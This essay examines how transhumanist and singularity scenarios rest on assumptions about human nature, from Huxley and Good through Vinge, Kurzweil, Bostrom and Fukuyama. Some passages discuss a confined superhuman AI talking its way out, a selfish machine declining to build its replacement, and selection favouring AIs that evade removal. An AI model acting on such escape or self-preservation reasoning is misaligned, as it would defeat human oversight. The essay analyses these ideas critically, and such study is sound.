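# Assumptions about human nature in scenarios of transhuman and post-singularity futures

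## What a scenario has to assume about people

Scenarios of transhuman and post-singularity futures describe what could happen to humanity once technology can greatly alter people or produce minds more capable than theirs. Philosophers, computer scientists, economists and novelists have been writing them for most of a century. To say what happens once the technology exists, an author has to assume something about what people want, how they think and what they are unable to do, although most of the argument about these scenarios is over whether the technology is possible and how soon. The usual name for these typical motives, ways of thinking and limits is "human nature", though some biologists and philosophers deny that there is any such thing.

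In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) reviewed the debate over whether AI will transform society and concluded that the two camps disagree mainly about history and how technology changes, and much less about technical facts. One of their examples is the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In a 1993 essay best known for the claim that nobody can predict superhuman minds, Vinge added to his earlier argument the premise that people want an advantage over their rivals so badly that somebody will build such a mind.

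### The terms and where they came from

Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, popularized the term "transhumanism." Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, dates its start to February 1951, when Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future. He lectured on it the same year. Many accounts, including Farman (2022) in *Transhumanism*, give 1957 instead. Huxley may not have coined the word. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) reports a suggestion that he found it in the work of the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall, who used it in 1940.

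Huxley (2015), *Transhumanism*, a journal reprint of his 1957 essay, contains the famous definition "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley relies surprisingly little on technology. He proposes education, handsome towns, a check on population growth and training in spiritual experience. His evidence is that quite average children, when taught well, can come to care about music and mathematics. He thought most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual powers, so his transhuman humanity has the nature people have now but uses it more fully.

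Later writers brought technology into the idea. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a reference text for the transhumanist movement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) treated the transhuman as an intermediate form on the way to the posthuman. He traced the word *transhuman* to the futurist FM-2030, who used it as short for "transitional human". It now commonly means a person whom technology has enhanced beyond the present human range in some respects but who is still recognisably human. A *posthuman* is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities greatly exceed those of anyone now alive. The noun *posthuman* comes from science fiction, and the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from a 1954 magazine story.

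Bostrom's posthumans could be heavily augmented people, human minds transferred to computers, or wholly artificial intelligences. He insisted that becoming posthuman would take radical modification of brains and bodies, not just a new self-image. So in the half-century after Huxley, transhumanist language shifted from fulfilling human nature to changing it, and people who call themselves transhumanists may disagree about which of these is the goal.

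The term *singularity* comes from mathematics and physics. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their known form. Vinge applied the word to machine intelligence in 1983. It has since acquired at least three senses, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished in *The Singularity*. In the loose sense, it is any accelerating technological change with unpredictable results. In a very strict sense, it is a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. In the core sense, it is an explosion of intelligence that starts when machines design better machines. A useful definition, close to Vinge's, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive change, after which events become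 much harder to foresee.

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. Brundage (2015) defined it in much the same way in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Chalmers defined it by comparison, as an intellect at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

A *scenario* is a connected description of how a future could unfold, including its assumptions and steps. The strategist Herman Kahn borrowed the word from film in the 1950s for his work on nuclear war. A scenario need not be a prediction. Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, while normative ones describe what should happen and how to get there. Huxley's essay is entirely normative. In an exploratory scenario, a premise such as "people want to be useful" is a claim about causes, and the forecast goes wrong if it is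 false. In a normative scenario, the premise also helps to set the standard of success, so an author who is mistaken about it can sincerely present as ideal a future that few people would choose.

### Good's argument of 1965

The reasoning behind the core sense of "singularity" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most later writers date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

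Chalmers rebuilt this with three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". The time limits are generous, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, whereas Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The third step relies on Good's reasoning. The argument also requires intelligence to be measurable and comparable across very different systems, and Chalmers granted that a critic could reject this assumption.

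Chalmers's argument relies on assumptions about human nature in its rider about defeaters. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems, and Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Disinclination and prevention depend on what people want and what they can organise, and even his example of a disaster, a nuclear war, is something people do to one another. In a footnote he stated the underlying psychological rule that a person who is able to do a thing, sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. But the four lines of his argument don't establish whether people are sufficiently motivated to build a machine cleverer than themselves. Fisher and Severini propose rivalry as the missing motive, and would add a "competition explosion" to the explosions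 of intelligence and of speed that Chalmers discussed.

Good's paper contained two further assumptions that people often omit when they quote it. Good opens by asserting that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which, if true, gives everyone a strong motive to build one. He also says that this machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers ends his quotation just before this condition. In 1962, Good had also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it, so the intelligence explosion depends on the motives of the machines as well as those of the people who build them.

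### Values, cognition and limits

Assumptions about people fall roughly into three kinds. Some concern *values*, such as whether people prefer rank to leisure or care about descendants quite unlike themselves. Others concern *cognition*, or how people reason and how fast. Good made one of these when he said that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation but that people had more imagination (quoted on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* page). On that premise, people stay useful as partners for a while. An author who thinks computers can also have imagination would leave that stage out. The rest concern *limits* on lifespan, attention and sympathy, and on how many people can cooperate and for how long.

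These kinds of assumption are easy to confuse. Suppose that nobody in a scenario stops a dangerous project. People may not want to stop it, they may want to avoid the harm but fail to see it coming, or they may see it coming and all want to stop, but not trust other groups to hold back. A reader who is given only the events cannot tell which assumption produced them, yet each calls for a different remedy. A treaty with inspectors may solve the problem of trust, but it does little about a public that is eager for the project to go ahead.

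### Four ways to treat human nature

An author also has to decide what happens to human nature during the story. The author can keep it fixed, extrapolate it to what people would become with more knowledge, time or practice, or have people redesign it. A fourth option is to have nonhuman minds decide the outcome.

The following example shows how much depends on a scenario's treatment of human nature. In a future society, machines do all paid work better and more cheaply than any person could, and they produce plenty for everyone. The machines stay the same in each version of the example, and only the treatment of human nature changes.

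If a scenario holds human nature fixed, people bring their present motives into the new economy. If they care a great deal about where they stand relative to their neighbours, they still compete amid abundance, but for things machines cannot multiply, such as the best address, public office or other people's admiration. Many who got their standing from a job lose that standing and resent the loss. Assuming different fixed motives gives a different result. If people are mostly sociable and work mainly because they have to, they enjoy their free time in the same society.

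Huxley's essay suggests how the extrapolated version would go. He held that understanding and enjoyment are ends in themselves and that most people have never had the chance to find this out. If they were freed from work and taught properly, after a generation or two they would want things that few people want now. Quarrels over rank would fade, because interest in rank came partly from scarcity and poor schooling. This outcome is much happier, but it rests on a guess about which present desires would survive better conditions, and Huxley's evidence from schoolchildren is rather slight.

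If people can redesign themselves, neither guess settles the matter. Bostrom suggests that posthumans might enjoy control over their own desires and moods. Someone who misses being needed could then remove the wish to be needed. The loss of work need not hurt anybody, but the same technique would let a government or an employer remove discontent instead of its causes. The outcome then depends on who chooses the changes and which desires guide the choice, and the first people to choose will still have unmodified motives.

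In the last version, the machines that do all the work also run the firms, the courts and the police, and what happens depends on their goals. People might live in comfort, be tolerated as a nuisance, or no longer exist. Human psychology still helps explain how the machines gained this control, but it gives the author little help in working out what happens afterwards.

Each successive treatment has less evidence behind it. Scenarios that keep human nature fixed can be compared, at least partly, with the lives of retired people, heirs and the long-term unemployed. Those that extrapolate can draw on the record of education. Almost no evidence exists for redesigned minds, and Bostrom warned that speculation about the detailed features of posthumans is likely to fail. Real scenarios also mix the treatments. Ray Kurzweil's merger of people with machines, for example, belongs somewhere between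 redesign and rule by other minds.

### Two errors about other minds

Two mistakes are tempting in scenarios with non-human minds. *Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits to something without adequate evidence that it has them, such as taking for granted that the machines in the workless society will resent their labour or feel grateful to their makers. *Anthropocentrism* is treating the human mind or human interests as the measure of all others. An author makes this mistake by calling the society a success because its people are comfortable, without asking whether the machines have interests too.

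An author can avoid anthropomorphism and still be anthropocentric, for example by insisting that machine minds will be utterly alien while counting only human welfare. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses "any man however clever", which makes humans the yardstick but ascribes no human feelings to the machine. That seems harmless as a definition, but it becomes a problem when an author goes on to assume that machine abilities will arrive in the same combination as human ones, or that progress will naturally pause near the human level. Farman also reports an objection from critics of humanism that the supposedly universal human of European thought long excluded women, Africans and indigenous peoples. Where that is true, an author who measures other minds against "the human" is measuring them against only some humans.

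### Whether there is a human nature at all

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1986 that modern evolutionary theory leaves no room for human nature as people have usually understood it. A species is a lineage, and an organism belongs to it by descent, so someone born without legs or the capacity for language is still human. Evolution works on variation between individuals, so a trait that every member of a species has and no other species shares is rare, and any that does appear is a temporary accident. Hull also distrusted the moral use of the idea, and asked why people must all be essentially the same to have human rights.

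In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Machery (2008) agreed that Hull's argument refutes the *essentialist* notion, on which human nature is a set of properties that are each necessary and together sufficient for being human. But he argued that it does not refute a *nomological* notion, on which human nature is the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. These include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, and fear at an unexpected noise, and none of them has to be universal or unique to humans. The belief that water is wet is not part of human nature, although nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it from experience. Human nature in this sense can change, and there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks part of it.

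According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, critics doubt that a mere list of common human traits adds much to knowledge. It adds that the effects of evolution are hard to separate from those of social learning, because human populations have long lived in surroundings that they restructured and learned from. Metapsychology's review of *Why We Disagree About Human Nature* reports that critics' doubts persisted through a decade of replies from Machery.

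The modest notion is probably enough for scenarios, up to a point. An author who holds human nature fixed needs only dependable tendencies, and Hull's argument does not undermine those. But they are tendencies of people who grew up in the surroundings humans have had so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny's view that even rational agency depends heavily on social support, and a society without paid work would change that support considerably. Machery's account also does not help those who, like Francis Fukuyama, defend human nature against enhancement, because it does not imply that anyone ought to keep the traits it lists.

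The two positions give odd results when applied to redesigned people. Under Hull's test of descent, an enhanced child of human parents is still human, whatever her abilities, at least until her kind becomes a separate species. Under Machery's account, a trait that engineers gave to everyone would presumably not be part of human nature, because it did not evolve. Huxley might well have counted such a trait, since he thought humanity had come to direct evolution.

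## Vinge's claim that superhuman minds cannot be predicted

Vernor Vinge first encountered the problem of superhuman minds as a science fiction writer. In a recollection reprinted in *Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong article on reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, he says he never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story. Vinge came to think that Campbell's objection also applied to forecasters.

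### The essay of 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on its steady improvement. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that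 single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, in which case the computers of the day could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and no singularity to occur.

Vinge argues by analogy with evolution that forecasts would fail. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that simulated possibilities much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded."

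This analogy supports a claim about speed better than one about unpredictability, because a faster process can still be easy to predict. Vinge saw part of this difficulty. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and said that a thousand years of thinking by a dog would probably not add up to any human insight. He expected "strongly" superhuman minds to be stranger, copying and merging parts of themselves and growing or shrinking to suit a problem. He thought that ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit such beings, because those ideas depend on minds being separate and stable. This is a reason to expect them to be strange, but people might still be able to predict some of what they do.

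### The assumption of natural competitiveness

Vinge was much more confident about people than about superhuman minds. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. He argued that automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country which bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He called the singularity an inevitable consequence of "the humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible. His firmest prediction therefore concerns human motives, which he assumed would stay the same until the singularity.

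Vinge also used those motives to predict which superhuman minds would exist. He argued that rules strict enough to make such a mind safe would also make it less able, and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous versions.

His argument against locking such a mind up has a different weakness, which is that it assumes the mind would want to escape. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and he had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk its way out. Thinking that fast might well make escape possible, but the prisoner wants to escape only because readers are imagining themselves in its place.

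The premise about competitiveness is also stronger than it looks, because it requires both that people compete and that rivals be unable to hold one another back for as long as the technology remains possible. In January 1993, two months before the symposium, governments opened for signature the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and provides for inspections. The treaty shows that competitive states sometimes accept mutual limits, though it hardly refutes Vinge, since a superhuman mind would be a far bigger prize than nerve gas. Vinge wrote that "evolutionary baggage" makes people see competition as deadlier than it now needs to be, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. He did not explain why people who could recognise this baggage would be unable to act against it.

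### The debate of September 1998

The economist Robin Hanson invited 34people to comment on the idea so that it would be examined properly, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen commented, and Vinge answered them. The argument then continued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for transhumanists.

In his answers, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still felt intuitively that superhumans would be unknowable, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for this and defended only the milder claim as "very credible." He had even begun to take seriously the idea of a superhuman whose conscious self was no deeper than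 a person's, but whose vast unconscious processing gave it something like extraordinarily good intuition.

The programmer Hal Finney attacked the stronger claim in one of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). A common analogy held that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects, so people could understand nothing about them. Finney replied that insects don't understand anything, so the comparison should rest on something they can do. Their behaviour has a rough model of the world built into it, which can be judged by whether it handles humans in its own terms, and it often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who want to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have prospered around humans without any grasp of human thought. By the same reasoning, people might predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their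 minds.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing at all can be predicted, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Lice and cockroaches are the insects whose habits happened to suit life with humans. A butterfly's instinct to flee from large moving things may help it escape a net, but it doesn't protect it from insecticide or the ploughing of its meadow, which may matter far more. Natural selection also had a very long time to adapt insects to large animals, while people would meet posthumans with no such preparation. People can, however, reason abstractly, which insects cannot. According to Vinge, Hanson's case rested largely on this ability, which would let a creature with human-level cognition understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly.

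In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording but questioned the timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would grant that humanity's descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that this would probably happen within a few years. Hanson could find only one argument for this, which he took to be that progress speeds up when the processors involved do. He thought history counted against it, because progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster without much change in economic growth.

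On 16 September, Vinge wrote to the list that his two points left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. Hanson replied the same day, in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, that he had been wrong to build the discussion around Vinge's concept. He complained that "singularity" seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who thought Vinge was right, agreed with Hanson that the idea was too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model with assumptions people could challenge.

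The complaint is fair. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that reportedly no one person fully understood a Boeing 747, and that large firms already made things too complex for any one mind to understand. If "less understandable" fits an aircraft manufacturer, it does not mark a break in history. To be testable, the claim would have to state what becomes unpredictable and to whom.

### Predicting the result without the moves

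Chess allows this kind of precision. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. At 200 points the figure is 0.76, and at 800 it is 0.99. The weaker player can therefore forecast the result of a long match rather well. What she can't do is foresee the moves. If she could always tell what her opponent would play, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong.

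*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how large this gap is. It describes Maia, a set of neural networks trained to predict human chess moves, each on 12 million online games between players of similar strength. The network trained on players rated about 1100 chose the same move as a strong setting of the chess engine Stockfish in 42% of positions, and the one trained on players rated about 1900 did so in 46%. Agreement rose by only four percentage points, although a player rated 800 points higher than an opponent would win almost every game. These figures measure agreement between programs, not guesses by people, and some of the agreement comes from obvious moves such as recapturing a piece. Even so, if each move were an independent 42% chance, the weaker network would match ten in a row about once in 6,000 attempts.

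Despite its strength, the engine was not good at predicting people, either. The Stockfish versions in the study matched human moves 33% to 41% of the time, and limiting how far ahead they searched made them weaker without making them play like weak humans. Maia matched over 50% because it had learned from human games. Predicting a mind's individual moves seems to require data about that kind of mind, and nobody has such data for a kind that does not yet exist.

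*Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show how someone can predict a result without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Suppose that before each move by Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, an observer writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any given position, she has the same expectations about both programs' next moves. She still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because she also knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that it found something she had missed, whereas she would take an unlikely move by RandomBlue to be a blunder.

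The forecast depends on knowing this goal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares it to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict the destination if the driver wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the streets.

Predicting an outcome from a player's skill fails badly when the player's goal is unknown. Suppose the stronger chess player has secretly decided to lose, to encourage a child. The rating difference is still 400 points, but the expected score of 0.91 no longer predicts the result. Greater skill makes the forecast even worse, because a better player is better at losing convincingly. Someone who knows only that a superhuman mind is extremely capable can therefore predict very little about what it will bring about, unless capability determines goals. According to the orthogonality thesis,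 a later claim about intelligence and motives, it does not.

Some inferences remain possible. A person who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could reasonably guess that they carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. But that is a conclusion about means, and people mostly want to know what a superhuman mind would do to them. Elo ratings also come from many past games under fixed rules, and a new kind of mind acting in the world would have no comparable record.

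### Selection as a substitute for psychology

Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be one of the simple things people could know about posthumans. If many minds compete and the successful ones multiply, an observer may be able to predict what the survivors will be like without knowing how any of them thinks.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks developed this into a full argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, with altruism arising only in limited circumstances, and that competition among developers may make selection a dominant force in AI development by weakening safety measures. The most influential AIs would then tend to be selfish. Hendrycks allowed that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition, in which case the conclusion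 would not follow. In his argument, the character of the machines therefore depends on whether Vinge's premise about people holds.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich doubt that this kind of selection would be blind. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry likens guided selection to domestication and blind selection to going feral. Breeders who control which animals reproduce can select for docility, and he thinks AI companies do much the same, because customers and regulators want obedient products. He gives the example of chess engines, which developers have selected for greater ability for decades without making them harder to control.

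Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments, but they find the distinction less reassuring. According to Boudry, they object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or coat colour, which hardly affect whether a farmer can control a cow, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may affect whether they can be controlled. They also argue that once AIs copy themselves without supervision, any imperfect attempt to remove them would favour those best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this last point, but expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

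The chess engines are weak evidence for Boudry's side, because an engine can only choose moves on a board and has no opportunity to resist control, however able it becomes. His distinction is still sound, and it limits what a forecaster can infer from selection. Selection favours whatever helps a thing get copied, which depends on who or what does the copying. If machines reproduce unsupervised, a forecaster can reasonably expect some drive to persist. If people choose which machines are copied, the forecaster has to know what those people want, which again requires assumptions about human nature. Selection offers no guidance about a single mind that has no rivals and makes no varied copies.

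### The thirty-year date

In March 2023, thirty years after the symposium, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could write fluent essays and pass many professional exams. It was not a superhuman intelligence. The evaluator METR later estimated that it had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around five minutes. If Vinge meant that the event would happen within thirty years, that was too short, although he had allowed until 2030.

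By late 2026 his range looks much better, though nobody has publicly shown a superintelligence in the full sense. In November, METR put the figure for the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis the same month, and an analyst writing as djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). AI has plainly passed the best humans in parts of mathematics, but it is weaker elsewhere. Baig, Joren and Benton found in *TASTE* (2026) that the best model they tested agreed with experts 60% of the time on which of two safety research proposals was better, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

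In 1998, Vinge also wrote that he would bet against a singularity if programmers kept building large systems by deterministic software engineering. If they turned to unpredictable methods resembling biology, he thought a singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. From about 2012, much of AI research shifted to neural networks, which developers train instead of programming line by line.

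A breakdown of forecasting is less evident. Vinge's condition was that greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, and something close to this is at least partly met, since AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Yet METR can fit a trend to the length of tasks that models complete, which doubles about every 3.6 months. Few mathematicians could have predicted how the recent proofs would go, but anyone could check that they were attempts to prove the stated theorem, because people had set the goal.

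## Kurzweil's merger with machines and the defenders of human nature

Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence were linking people to computers and improving their brains. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works on AI at Google, centred his scenario on the link with computers. In his version, people become the superhuman minds rather than being replaced by them. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes the singularity as a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly and erases the distinction between human and machine. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both the scenario and its dates.

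### The timetable

Kurzweil expects AI to pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it by text could not tell it from a human. He expects that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. By about 2045, this would multiply their intelligence millions of times. In a Science Friday interview about the newer book, he kept both dates but thought AI would probably pass the Turing test sooner.

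He derives these dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. In 2005, he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would make it 1,024 times as fast after a century. He estimated that the twentieth century's progress equaled about twenty years at the rate of 2000, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at that rate.

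The trend in computing has held up well. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Medicine has advanced more slowly. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical book chapter, he claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. It is harder to judge whether machines have passed the Turing test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires much longer interviews.

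Kurzweil says that AI will extend people rather than compete with them. That depends on the order of events, and his own dates put human-level AI several years before the merger. By late 2026, AI was proving famous theorems, while brain implants were still mainly medical devices. His claim also depends on what the added parts of the mind are like. He expects them to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. At a thousand to one, the biological brain would do about 0.1% of the thinking, and the merged person's motives could depend mostly on how somebody designed the rest. Kurzweil predicts that merged people will be funnier, sexier and better at music, but cheaper computing doesn't make these admired traits more likely than spite or vanity.

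### A person as a pattern

The merger preserves people only if a person can survive a change of material. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", someone who regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality. In his essay *Who am I — What am I*, which he chose for reissue in 2020, he points out that the body constantly replaces its molecules. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water changes every moment.

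The biology is a little overstated. Most neurons keep the same DNA for life, so he is not made of completely different matter from month to month. But few people would say that those particular atoms make him who he is, and the essay raises a much harder problem:

1. Someone could scan Kurzweil in his sleep and build a perfect copy. He might never learn of it, so the copy is not him.
2. If they then destroyed the original, that would be the end of him, however convincing the copy was.
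3. Replacing his parts gradually leads to the same result, with a new version and no old one, so it would also be the end of him.
4. But his body already replaces its parts gradually. It seems to follow that he is always being replaced by someone else who resembles him.

Kurzweil leaves this dilemma open. The easiest claim to resist is that two processes are equivalent because they end in the same state. Suppose the members of a choir leave one at a time over forty years, and each newcomer learns the songs from those who remain. Most people would call it the same choir. If a manager dismissed everyone one night and hired strangers who had learned the songs from recordings, many would call it a new one. Every singer has been replaced in both cases, so the history can matter as well as the result. Chalmers, in his paper on the singularity, was also more comfortable with gradual uploading than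 with sudden copying. The analogy is limited because whether a choir is the same one is partly a matter of convention, whereas someone facing the procedure wants to know whether he will wake up.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that identity is not what matters in survival, and that a copy with the right psychological connections to the original could be about as good as ordinary survival. This fits the pattern view better than Kurzweil's own reaction, which is that he might object if someone told him his copy was ready and his old body was no longer needed. A consistent patternist would have much less reason to object, so Kurzweil seems to care about continuity as well as pattern. His merger can provide continuity if it is gradual enough, but a scenario that relies on scanning and copying, such as Hanson's economy of emulated workers, cannot.

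In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar treats the decision to upload as a wager like Pascal's. If uploading preserves the person, those who upload gain a faster and more durable mind. If it doesn't, they die and a machine takes their place. Agar expects that by then medicine will also let people who stay biological live long and healthy lives. They would therefore give up relatively little by refusing to upload, and could die by accepting, though the argument is weaker for someone who is already dying.

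### Whether people want to exceed their limits

Kurzweil also assumes that an inborn drive to push their bodies and minds past their current limits sets humans apart, and that this drive is what will still be human after the merger. This is partly true of human history, but it gives strange results as a test of who is human, because it would include an artificial mind bent on improving itself and exclude a contented monk.

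Psychologists in Helsinki have studied how people react to mind uploading, one way of exceeding human limits. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. In the basic story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy their functions to a computer. His body then falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. People who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn the upload more, while those who knew a lot of science fiction or feared death tended to approve. It made no important difference whether the mind ended up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

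Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, gave a similar story to 1,007 people recruited online and measured their moral approval on a scale from 1 to 7. Approval averaged 4.58 among those who believed that death ends the conscious self, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered approved slightly less, with a correlation of −0.19 that accounts for under 4% of the variation. An earlier analysis of the same respondents, described in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, found more approval among people with utilitarian or manipulative leanings.

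These studies are weaker evidence about the pattern view than they seem, because the story states that the scientist wakes up. Participants also judged whether he acted rightly, and a person could approve of his choice without wanting to do the same. About two-thirds of the people recruited for the 2023 survey were atheists or agnostics, so a more religious population might well approve less. Still, averages so close to the midpoint are hard to reconcile with a universal longing to leave biology behind. Kurzweil's scenario may not require that longing if a keen minority gains such an advantage that everyone else has to follow. It would then depend more on Vinge's premise about competition than on any shared wish to exceed limits.

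Bostrom made a subtler case in his essay "Transhumanist Values", arguing that your present values could favour states of mind you cannot yet imagine. He drew on the philosopher David Lewis's account of value, on which something is a value for you if you would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and clear thinking. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, give the example of a tribe of *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of early humans, debating whether to acquire modern human intelligence. Its members could not have foreseen poetry or humour, so they could not have weighed them in the decision.

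The requirement of "perfect acquaintance" is difficult to meet because, if you can get to know a posthuman state only by becoming posthuman, the change may also alter the dispositions you are supposed to judge it with. A drug that made all its users glad they took it would pass a careless version of the test. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, argues that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman is that it would be better than being human, and he finds Bostrom's defence of that claim badly deficient. Bostrom's argument shows that dislike of an unfamiliar state is weak evidence against it, but it gives little reason to think that any particular posthuman state would be good.

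### Equal rights and Factor X

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thought that enhancement threatened equal rights. In *Transhumanism* (2004), he argued that these rights depend on a belief that all people share an essence which matters more than their differences in beauty or intelligence. He asked what rights people who transform themselves into something superior will claim over those left behind. In his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he called this essence "Factor X" and defined it as what remains when a person's accidental traits are stripped away. He identified it with reason, moral choice, language and the human range of emotions, taken as a whole. A reviewer in The Christian Century agreed that rights need roots in human nature but thought the list too thin, and asked about faith, hope and love.

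Newborn babies are a bigger problem for Factor X than the missing virtues are. They cannot yet reason or speak, and Fukuyama did not want to deny them rights. He could say that they belong to a kind of being that normally develops these abilities, but then an enhanced child of human parents seems to qualify too.

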